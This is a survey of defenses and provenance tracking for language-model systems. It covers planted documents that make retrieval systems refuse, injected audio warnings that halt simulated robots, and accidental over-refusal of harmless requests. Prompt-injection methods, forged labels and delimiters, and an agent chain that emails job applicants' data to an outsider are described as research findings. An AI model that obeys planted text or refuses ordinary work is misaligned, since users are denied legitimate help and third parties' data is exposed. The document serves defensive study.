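| Relevance check | Removes passages that don't fit the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Refusal verification | Has a second model check whether the documents support the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
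| Plausibility check | Rejects uploads that look fabricated | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier | Rejects uploads that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

No defense helped much on all three question sets. A few slightly increased refusals, probably because a filter that removes genuine passages and keeps the planted one leaves the model with less genuine text to base an answer on. Rewording the question helped a lot on MS-MARCO but hardly at all on the other two.

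Refusal verification is the most instructive failed defense because it resembles what a reviewer might do on appeal. After a refusal, a second model (GPT-5.2 again) reads the question, all the retrieved documents and the reply, and the system rejects the refusal if the model decides the documents don't support it. This lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, because the planted document supplies a reason to refuse and the verifier therefore finds the refusal well supported.

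A human reviewer who asked the same question would often reach the same wrong answer, because the refusal does follow from the documents, but one of them is false. To discover that, the reviewer would need to look up the supposed court order or find out who uploaded the document, and the verifier did neither. Using the same model as target and verifier can't have helped, and Li and colleagues don't report a test with a different one.

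Checking a document's claims might be a better defense than judging its style. When Li and colleagues removed the invented specifics from the documents, the plausibility check rejected most of the documents and the attack's success rate on NQ fell to 11.1%. An attacker therefore has to include specific claims, which a system with access to reliable records could test.

### False alarms for robots

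The same weakness appears when the planted text is speech. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, simulated a household robot run by a language model. At each step, the model received a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of what the microphone picked up, then chose an action. An attacker needs only a hidden speaker that plays a short safety warning, but Steinberg and Gal, working in simulation, put the words straight into the transcript.

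With no defense, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on which of four models controlled it. Three different warnings stopped it in 79% to 98% of trials, compared with 29% to 80% for the same warning repeated three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That would be sensible if the warnings came from separate sensors, but here they all came from one attacker.

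Warnings that the camera image could disprove, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. A report of an overheating motor worked more often because the image couldn't disprove it. TabooRAG's invented legal and physical risks have the same advantage, since the model can't check them using only its context.

Steinberg and Gal also tested whether safety training causes models to stop. They used a version of Qwen3-VL-32B without the internal features associated with refusing. It stopped for 14.5% of injected warnings, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. The test covered only one model and a different task, but the result counts against the idea that safety training is the main cause. Taking statements in its context seriously may be enough to make a model vulnerable.

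None of the seven system prompts tested, six of them written as defenses, solved the problem. The one instructing the model to distrust all audio reduced the rate of full stops to between 2% and 30%. But with that prompt, the robot run by Qwen3-VL spent most trials acknowledging the alarm instead of doing its job, and all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

The study also includes an early test of source labels, in which the transcript marked the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown. The labels clearly reduced stops for only one model, InternVL3.5, from 11.8% to 4.9% across all phrases and prompts. They made almost no difference for GPT-5-Nano, and the rate was slightly higher with labels for the other two models. A correct label is of little use to a model that hasn't learned to use it, although it could still help an investigator afterward.

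### Refusals that nobody planned

Documents can also cause refusals that their writers didn't intend. Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025), in *COVER*, call this "context-driven over-refusal", in which material supplied with a harmless request triggers the model's safety behavior. Religious texts are one source, since many contain violent passages. The hospital user with the vaccine review could run into the same problem.

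*SafeConstellations* (2026) reports that models keep refusing text with harmful content even when asked only to translate it or judge its sentiment. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) finds that refusals depend on both the intent of the question and the contamination of the retrieved documents. Both papers propose adjusting the model's internal activations to reduce unnecessary refusals.

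A stricter system prompt can increase these refusals in some models and reduce them in others. When Li and colleagues switched to a prompt that stressed safety, TabooRAG's success rate on NQ rose by about 19 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and fell by about 10 on Qwen3-32B. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that some models may become more cautious when they have no explicit directions. A developer would have to test a stricter or looser prompt on the model in use to know whether it prevents these refusals.

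Models fail to answer some questions even when no document has been planted. Shafran et al. found that Gemini 1.5 Pro wouldn't say where *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question set off its filter for sexually explicit content. They and Li et al. therefore excluded questions that a model had failed to answer before the attack. If Li et al. had included them, TabooRAG's measured success rate on GPT-5.2 would have risen from 76.3% to 87.0% on NQ, by counting failures that the planted documents didn't cause.

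## How can a system record where each part of its context came from?

An application can identify the source of each segment when it assembles the context, because it has just received the message, opened the attachment or fetched the page. If it doesn't record those sources before joining the segments into one stream, anyone who later investigates a block has to guess them from the text.

Running a blocked request again is a poor substitute for a record, because a RAG system that uses vector search may not retrieve the document that triggered the block the second time. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 queries against a collection of 1,060 documents and found that a typical vector search returned different documents for 80% of the queries.

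A provenance label records where a segment of the context came from and how far to trust it. Most research on these labels aims to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in documents, so the tests measure whether a model treats text as its label specifies. The results are mixed, but a label that the model ignored can still help to trace a block if it is correct and still available after the block.

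### What a label should hold

*LMLineage* (2026), a design for tracking sources in AI agents, labels each part of the context as system prompt, user prompt, web content, tool result, earlier conversation, stored memory or the model's own output. Each label also gives the specific origin, such as a web address or file name. Labels in *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) also include a timestamp and a trust rating. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) labels the items in an agent's long-term memory and records who wrote each one, along with a hash of the original data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data changes.

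Knowing who can write to a source also helps trace a block. Only a few employees can edit a hospital's budget, while anyone with an account can edit a Wikipedia talk page. The label should also show whether the user asked for the text or an agent found it on its own. Without that field, a user could put dangerous text on a web page, ask the assistant to fetch it, and have it recorded as a stranger's.

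Here is a possible label for the vaccine review in the three-file request. All the details are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Segment | 5 of 5, characters 18,204 to 96,511 of the context |
| Source address | "Board papers" folder on the hospital's shared drive |
| Who can write there | 14 staff accounts, and anyone who has the editing link |
| How and when it arrived | Attached through the web app, December 3, 2026, 09:14 |
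| Who asked for it | The user |
| Hash of the file | 9f2c 71ab … |
| Trust level | Outside text, author unknown |

This label doesn't identify who wrote the pathogen passage, but a reviewer can start from it. Outsiders with the link could have changed the file, so the reviewer can compare its hash with that of the journal's copy. If the hashes match, the passage was in the published article. A mismatch is less informative, because some publishers stamp each download with the date and the reader's institution, which also changes the hash.

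The trust level is the least reliable field because it is a judgment, and designers disagree about it. Ouyang and Hou classify a user's prompts as trusted, while Peh suggests "partially trusted" for logged-in users and "untrusted" for the public. An application that stored only the trust level would lose the facts behind it, so it should store those facts and work out the trust level when needed.

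An application also needs new labels when the model summarizes a document or saves a note about it, and carrying labels through rewritten text is much harder than attaching them to the original. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, recommends recording what evidence a stored note came from and how the agent transformed that evidence.

### Message roles

Every major provider already uses message roles as a basic label for where context came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how roles work across providers. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a separate message type for tool results. Anthropic's interface returns them as marked blocks inside a user message, so a log that kept only the outer role would record a fetched web page as something the user sent.

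An agent's own software can also replace a correct role with a wrong one. He and colleagues found that all six coding agents they tested could turn text from a file into a user message, for example when one agent handed a task to another. An automatic reviewer that checks risky actions could then treat a stranger's text as the user's consent. A label that stays with the original text would still record where it came from.

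Even a correct role label may have little effect on the model. When Ye and colleagues tagged text written in a user's style as tool output, four open models still represented it internally as mostly user text.

### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried to make the source of a document more obvious to the model. They tested three ways of marking it:

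- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the mark runs through the whole document.
- Encoding rewrites the document in a scheme such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can still read.

In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything inside it.

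Hines and colleagues tested these methods with 1,000 documents that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defense, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for roughly 50% to 60% of them. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% on summaries, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo became worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models. Microsoft now offers encoding as a preview feature that is off by default. It makes documents longer, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding to users who didn't ask about it.

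An attacker who learns the delimiters can put them in a document to make it appear to end early, so the text that follows seems to come from outside it. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against using delimiters alone and suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it. For a five-character marker drawn from a set of 20, the chance is one in 3.2 million.

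Google later tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an e-mail. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the words of the attack so that the model no longer treated them as a command. They may not have given the model any information about where the text came from. Google expects the method to work less well in some languages.

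### StruQ

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has the application submit its instructions and its data separately. A front end joins the two with reserved separators and deletes anything in the data that imitates those separators. Chen, Piet and colleagues then trained a model on examples with extra instructions in the data, teaching it to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

Handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the trained models. An automated search that used the model's internal parameters still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later used more varied tasks, and the same kind of search succeeded more than 80% of the time against StruQ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a related method,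 gave essentially no protection against attackers who adapt to the defense. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported that several defenses that did well on fixed tests, including Meta SecAlign, failed up to half the time once the attacker could keep revising the text.

These failures all occur in the trained model. The front end is ordinary software and removes every exact copy of a separator. But its label has only two values, and "data" covers both a user's own notes and a stranger's web page. The label therefore shows that the model shouldn't follow instructions in the text, but not whose text it is.

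### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool results. When a search result contained a planted instruction, they trained the model to answer as if the instruction were not there. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

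Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a formula. Let Bᵢ be the set of replies still allowed after level i, and Cᵢ the replies that would satisfy the instructions at that level. Starting from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer requires English, the user asks for one paragraph per file, and a fetched page tells the model to answer only in French. No reply can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the page's instruction and follows the other two.

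Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts like these while another model continually generated new attacks. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues found that OpenAI's and NVIDIA's training sets lacked cases in which two sources assign different tasks. Adding such cases improved the two models they tested.

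The hierarchy helps less against planted refusals than these scores suggest, because it only ranks instructions. TabooRAG's invented court order doesn't rule out any reply under the formula, but it can still cause the model to refuse.

Labeling text with the wrong role can cause a refusal. Wallace and colleagues trained a model to ignore planted instructions in search results but to refuse some user messages that try to override the system prompt. If a user pastes in a web page that contains such an attempt, the model may refuse because the text is now part of the user's message, although it would have ignored the same words in a tool result. The trained model also refused some harmless requests. Guo and colleagues added to their training data harmless requests that look forbidden, and unnecessary refusals became rarer on tasks of that kind but not on a separate test.

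### What commercial filters accept

Companies that build on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud can add a ready-made safety filter and give it some information about sources.

*Apply tags to user input to filter content*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes tags that a developer can place around the text that Amazon's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, should check. The filter skips everything outside the tags, or checks the whole prompt if there are none. AWS suggests tagging only the user's question when the search results come from a trusted collection. In the three-file request, tagging only the user's sentence would stop this filter from reacting to the review, but it would also let a dangerous file through unchecked. The tags record which text the developer chose to check, but they don't identify the source of the remaining text.

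The prompt-attack filter is an exception because it doesn't work without the tags. AWS explains that a developer's system prompt and a user's attempt to override it can look alike. The filter can tell them apart only if the user's text is tagged.

A separate Amazon service, InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns scores and leaves the decision to the developer. According to AWS's *Concepts*, each message is labeled with the role of system, user or assistant. There is no role for a document or a tool result, so a developer checking a web page has to submit it under one of those three. The service gives the exact position of any personal information it finds, but only a severity score for harmful content.

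Microsoft's Prompt Shields come closer to supporting attribution, because a request has separate fields for the user's prompt and for documents, and the service returns a verdict on each document. It looks for different attacks in each field, and Microsoft lists the user as the attacker for the prompt and a third party as the attacker for documents. The attribution is accurate only if the application fills in the fields correctly. If the application pastes an attachment into the user's prompt, the service may attribute an attack in the attachment to the user.

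Prompt Shields also look for attempts to manipulate the model, and a passage on growing a pathogen isn't one. Microsoft's list of document attacks includes an "Availability" type, which covers commands that make the model unusable or block one of its abilities. A planted order to refuse would fit that description, but a false claim that an answer is illegal might not, because it isn't a command.

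Microsoft checks the latest user message separately for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Developers can mark a document inside that message so the filter can check it for planted instructions and check whether the model's answer agrees with it. Microsoft doesn't say whether the marked document still counts as the user's text in the check for violence. If it does, a violent passage in the document would appear in the results as violent user content.

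### Where labels go wrong

Pasted text is probably the most common problem. When a user copies text from a website into the chat box, the application receives it as part of her message. The application can detect that she pasted the text, but usually not where she got it. Labeling the text as pasted would still warn a reviewer that she may not have written it.

Uploaded files cause a similar error. The application can identify who attached the vaccine review and can easily record her as its source, although she only passed it on. Recording the source and the person who asked for the text in separate fields prevents this, provided the application can identify the source. It often can't if the file came from her own computer.

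Better labeling on the provider's servers can't help when software on the user's computer has added the trigger, as with the doctored templates that Zhang and colleagues studied. Peh assumes that the software creating the labels is sound, as do Ouyang and Hou.

In a shared chat, the application may give every participant the role "user". If one of them posts text meant to trigger the safety filter, the filter blocks the next person's question. To trace the block to whoever posted the text, the system has to label each message with the sender's individual account and keep that label when the application resends the conversation.

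An attacker can also write a false label into a document such as a web page, either by adding a line that attributes the next paragraph to the user or by copying the application's markers. Ye and colleagues found that models often treat these labels as true even when they are written in plain words, and researchers have since measured how forged labels affect safety filters.

### Labels in the text and labels outside it

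Hines and colleagues compare this weakness to an old flaw in phone networks, which sent their control signals as tones on the same line as the caller's voice. People learned to make free calls by imitating the tones. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the right one, as Chen and colleagues recount in their paper on StruQ. Phone companies fixed the flaw by sending the control signals over a separate channel.

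Roles, delimiters and spotlighting all put the source label in the same stream as the text, because that stream is a language model's only input. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to give current models a separate channel.

An application can also keep its labels outside the text. *LMLineage* stores each label with the starting position and length of the passage it describes. Text in a document can't change this record, even if it imitates a label perfectly, because the application never reads its labels from the document. An application can use markers in the text to guide the model and keep an outside record for whoever has to explain a block.

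Markers in the text still need protection, and AWS recommends a new random tag name for every request. Microsoft asks developers to escape document contents, which means rewriting special characters so that the software treats them as ordinary text.

### What a signature adds

An outside label is safe from the document but not from someone who can edit the log, or from a faulty program that passes the label along. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The software that creates the label signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In Peh's design:

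signature = Sign(secret key, H(text ‖ label))

H is the hash, and ‖ means joining the two pieces before hashing them. If either the text or the label changes, the signature no longer matches. A plain hash is weaker, because an attacker who knows the method can compute a new one to match the forged text. *A2AS* (2025), another proposal, puts a hash of each user message's content, origin and metadata in the tags around the message.

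Peh places a gateway in front of the model to check every signature. Signing and checking took about 2 milliseconds per request. Peh reports that successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 260 in 300 attempts to none. The signatures probably contributed little to that drop, because Peh also told the models to distrust text marked as untrusted, and the attacks in that test didn't forge any labels. Peh tested a forged label only once, and the gateway caught it.

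The gateway rejected the whole prompt, as Peh's rules require when any signature fails. This gives attackers a new way to block other people, because a fake label placed in a document stops every request that includes the document, much as Anthropic's test string did. Peh doesn't consider denial-of-service attacks. A safer gateway would escape or delete the fake label and let the rest of the request through, as StruQ's front end does with forged separators.

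Signatures can also protect the order of events. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, update a running hash after each step an agent takes:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature of the request ‖ result)

A system can log the passages in its context with a chain of hashes, computed with a standard function such as SHA-256. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can insert a passage into the history without changing every hash that follows. The company that runs the system could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless someone outside the company holds a copy of a later hash. That risk would matter if a user appealed a block.

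Sulpovar and colleagues apply the same idea to documents. Every version has an author, a time and a hash linked to the previous version, and the system logs which version an agent read. If the hospital's shared drive worked this way, a reviewer could see which version first contained the pathogen passage and which account saved it. Of the labels described here, this one would most help a user whose file an outsider had altered.

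A valid signature shows that whoever held the key vouched for this text with this label. It doesn't show that the label was right, that nobody had stolen the key, or that the text is true. Ouyang and Hou point out that a tool can sign a genuine result that contains an attacker's words, if the tool read something the attacker controls. A signed label on Tom's talk page would have proved that his software fetched the page at a certain time and that the page contained the test string. Someone would still have had to check the page's Wikipedia edit history to find out who put the string there.

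## How far can taint tracking follow text that a model has rewritten?

When an agent summarizes or translates a labelled document, the new text has no label unless the system derives one. Taint tracking does this by copying source labels to everything computed from labelled data. The method comes from ordinary software, where each instruction has known inputs. With a language model, it can still list the sources that might have contributed to a block, but the list can grow to include everything the agent has read.

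### Labels in ordinary programs

Taint tracking needs a list of sources, where data enters a program (such as a web form), and a list of sinks, the operations to protect (such as a payment). Data from a source gets a label, and propagation rules set the label of every value the program computes from it. When labelled data reaches a sink, the system can stop the operation or record it.

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave these rules a general form. She arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both, called their join. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use the same structure for AI agents. If a program computes y from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

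label(y) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where ⊔ is the join. The simplest lattice has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is. A richer one labels data with the set of people who could have written it, and the join is the union of the sets. If Ann and Bob can write to one file, and Bob and Carl to another, text that combines the files gets the label {Ann, Bob, Carl}. Under this rule, a label can grow but never shrink.

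### A block one week later

For example, a user might ask an agent to compare two web pages, A and B, about disinfectants. The agent writes a summary and saves it to memory. A week later, the user asks for a cleaning notice based on the summary, and a safety filter blocks the request.

| Text | One-bit label | Set of sources |
|---|---|---|
| User's first request | Trusted | {user} |
| Page A | Untrusted | {A} |
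| Page B | Untrusted | {B} |
| Summary saved to memory | Untrusted | {user, A, B} |
| User's request a week later | Trusted | {user} |
| Whole context that the filter blocked | Untrusted | {user, A, B} |

The one-bit label shows only that the context included some outside text, which is true of almost everything an agent does. It also hides what the user contributed, because the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. A user who typed a dangerous request could get the "untrusted" label by having the agent open any web page first.

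The set of sources keeps the user on the list of possible triggers, but it can rule out other sources. If the agent read page C that day for an unrelated task, C isn't in the set and a reviewer can ignore it. The set doesn't show whether page A, page B or the user triggered the filter, and it would include B even if the model hadn't used B in the summary.

The memory also has to keep the label. If the agent saved only the summary's text, the later context would seem to contain only the user's request and the agent's own notes, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect a source other than the user.

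### Explicit and implicit flow

Older trackers follow values from one memory location to the next. This doesn't work inside a language model, which can draw on any part of its context for any word it writes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes two ways a source can then affect a sink.

In an explicit flow, content from the source reaches the sink, either copied or reworded. In one test case, a web page contains a hidden request to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and put it in a report. The agent's report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the note, so a search for matching text finds nothing.

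In an implicit flow, the source affects what happens at the sink, but none of its content appears there. Suppose a harmless page recommends looking up a product in a toxicology database. The agent does so, and the database entry triggers the filter. The entry contains no words from the page, but the agent wouldn't have opened it without the page. Cai and colleagues define implicit flow by asking whether the operation at the sink would disappear or change if the source were replaced with neutral text.

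A cautious system can cover both kinds of flow within a single model call by attaching every label in the model's context to its answer. Costa and colleagues start from this rule because nobody can yet trace labels precisely through a language model. They acknowledge that the rule may be overly conservative.

### When everything carries every label

The main objection to taint tracking is that this cautious rule soon makes the labels useless. Everything an agent writes while a web page is in its context counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable.

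Costa and colleagues tested a simple agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They gave the agent one label for its whole conversation and stopped it from taking sensitive actions once that label became untrusted. The labels were correct but covered too much of the conversation, so the agent completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o and no attack, the share of Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%, and the share of banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

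The same problem leaves anyone investigating a block with a long list of possible sources. If an agent has read 60 pages in one conversation, the list includes all 60, so the reviewer learns little about what triggered the filter.

### CaMeL

One reply to the objection is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a design that Willison first proposed in 2023. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the documents. A privileged model can use tools but reads only the user's request, and it refers to a document's content by a name such as "email-summary-1" without seeing the text.

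CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds taint tracking to this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which, so the address inherits the e-mail's label. Without that label, an attacker could plant a different address in the e-mail and receive the reminder, even though the program was correct.

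*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two labels on each value, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. The interpreter checks both against a set of rules before every tool call. Denning's rule works well here because a program, unlike a model, has known inputs at each step. Nobody can see inside the quarantined model, but it reads only what the program passes to it, so its answer needs only the labels on those inputs.

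CaMeL stops attacks very reliably but also prevents much useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 49 of the 97, blocked 26 and got 22 wrong. The loss of completed tasks may be shrinking as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran CaMeL on a benchmark of professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

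Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to read a database, one to coordinate and one to send messages. The coordinator copied text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated all instructions as trusted. A planted line in the database then made the messaging agent e-mail job applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed its own rules, but anyone who checked the messaging agent's labels would have found only a trusted instruction.

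Their fix sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels on the data. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the fix. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test shows little about how much CaMeL helps the newest models.

A tracker that follows only what a program does can also miss the effect of what it doesn't do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show this in CaMeL with an example that dates from the 1970s. A program is meant to keep a bank balance secret:

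1. It sets two variables, tmp and rich, to true. Neither has a label.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, it sets tmp to false.
3. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false.

At the end, rich is true exactly when the balance is high, so it reveals the secret. But CaMeL adds a label only when an assignment runs. With a high balance, the program skips step 3, so rich never gets a label. With a low balance, it skips step 2, so tmp has no label to pass on. An investigator who relied on these labels would wrongly rule out the balance as an influence.

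### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, also uses a quarantined model but hides less from the main one. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the conversation so far. If the data would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can read everything else directly.

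FIDES can also limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model gets a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model instead of reading the e-mails itself. FIDES labels that answer as untrusted and as a single yes-or-no value. A rule can then allow the agent to act on it, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

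On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the simple agent without rules. Neither the simple agent nor FIDES let any attack succeed with rules on, but FIDES completed more Slack tasks (47.6% against 20.0%) and banking tasks (52.5% against 37.5%) under those rules. It did worse on travel tasks (41% against 73%), where the rules allowed many actions and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, its travel score rose to 68%.

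Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, which favors FIDES. The results therefore show how well FIDES carries correct labels forward, and an application with poor labels would do worse.

The guarantee for FIDES also covers only explicit flows. An e-mail can still influence which tools the agent calls, and in what order, through a series of permitted yes-or-no answers. FIDES's designers chose this limit because blocking all implicit flows would rule out most useful tasks.

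### Finer labels and rules for removing them

Labelling smaller units can reduce over-tainting. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose description is trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if someone else did. A system that labels each field separately can trust one part of the event without trusting the rest. This gets harder inside a model's context, because the model can combine any of the fields in a single sentence.

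*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each source. The labels for a summary might then show that it carries a lot of information about page A and only a little about page B. That would help a reviewer decide which page to check first, but a short phrase from page B could still have triggered the filter.

Another method, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and others, looks for the messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer can have a shorter label because the model computed it from fewer inputs.

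A system can also let an agent remove labels under set conditions. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can *endorse* a value, meaning mark untrusted data as fit for a particular use. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the agent has to rely on the file's payment details. In the banking part of AgentDojo, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When it could not endorse values, the agent resisted that attack but completed noticeably fewer tasks.

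These rules could destroy evidence of where a value came from if the system kept only one label. Endorsing the file makes it acceptable to act on, but the payment details still came from the file. A system that is also used to trace blocks should keep two records, one for what the agent may do with a value and another for where the value came from. Endorsement should change only the first. A yes-or-no answer in FIDES also needs both records, because it may be too short to carry an instruction but can still affect which document the agent opens next.

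### NeuroTaint

CaMeL and FIDES track labels while an agent works. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, analyzes the agent's log afterward to infer which sources reached which sinks. It saves source labels with each item in the agent's memory and recovers them when the agent reads the item again, even days later. In the disinfectant example, this would connect the saved summary to pages A and B.

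At each sink, NeuroTaint checks for explicit flow in four ways. It searches for a unique code that it added to the source text, measures how much of the wording in the source and the sink text matches, compares their meaning, and repeats the comparison with smaller chunks of the source. The chunks help when the relevant passage is one paragraph of a long page.

If all four checks fail, NeuroTaint looks for implicit flow. It gives a language model the agent's history with one source replaced by neutral text. The model predicts whether the agent would still have taken the same action, and scores its own confidence in that prediction.

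Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 cases across 20 agent programs. Information flowed from the source to the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. This gives it an F1 score, which combines missed flows and false alarms, of 0.928 out of 1. Results for some of the main groups show where it does well and badly:

| Type of case | Cases | Correct |
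|---|---|---|
| Content reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 |
| No flow, ordinary case | 140 | 139 |
| No flow, source and output on the same topic | 14 | 0 |
| No flow, model already knew the information | 6 | 5 |

NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 cases where the source and the output merely covered the same topic. This is a serious weakness for tracing blocks, because a virologist's agent reads many pages about viruses, and the virologist's own questions are about viruses too. NeuroTaint could link a blocked request to a page that did not influence it, which would wrongly clear the user or accuse the page's author.

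The low number of false alarms elsewhere may also understate how many an investigator would see. Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but a stricter 0.95 in the rules for safe control cases. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which cases were safe, so couldn't choose the threshold that way.

Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES scored only 0.522, but the comparison isn't very informative. FIDES is meant to stop actions as they happen, and the team adapted it to judge flows. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent programs, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

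All these results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of flows, down from 93.5%, partly because the stronger model may refuse before it reaches the sink. A study of blocks would need to explain those refusals.

### A filter's verdict as the sink

These three systems look for harmful actions, such as sending private data to a stranger. They would need several changes to track labels to a filter's verdict instead.

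The filter has already stopped the request, so the label would become a record for a later reviewer. An overly broad label would no longer prevent useful work, but it would leave the reviewer with too many possible sources.

The system would also have to record labels in more places. FIDES normally checks them just before a tool call, since it treats calls to the model as harmless. A filter can fire during any model call, so each one needs a label:

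label(verdict at time t) = join of the labels of everything the filter has read by time t

This includes the developer's system prompt and the model's own partial answer. A page that the agent fetched after the block can't be in the set.

The user's text needs a label too. FIDES and CaMeL trust the user's request by default because they protect the user from outsiders. But the user may be the one who triggered the filter, so the label should identify the user as the source without marking the request as trusted or untrusted.

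Text matching would be of little use because the filter's verdict is a number or a single word and contains nothing from the text that caused it. Every flow into the verdict is implicit, so NeuroTaint's four checks for explicit flow would have nothing to compare, leaving only the model's prediction. Matching the sources against the model's partial answer would help only if the passage the model was paraphrasing also triggered the filter.

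Isolation would probably help the most. Suppose the hospital user's assistant sent each of her three files to the quarantined model in a separate call. If the filter blocked the call with the vaccine review, that call's label would list only the user and the review, and the assistant could still summarize the budget and the minutes. The privileged model never reads the pathogen passage, so the passage couldn't cause a block there. The studies of CaMeL and FIDES described here didn't test this. They measured whether planted text made an agent act, not whether it stopped an agent from acting.

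The drawback is that a filter reading each call alone would again miss requests split across calls. If the filter read all the calls together, its verdict would carry the labels from every call.

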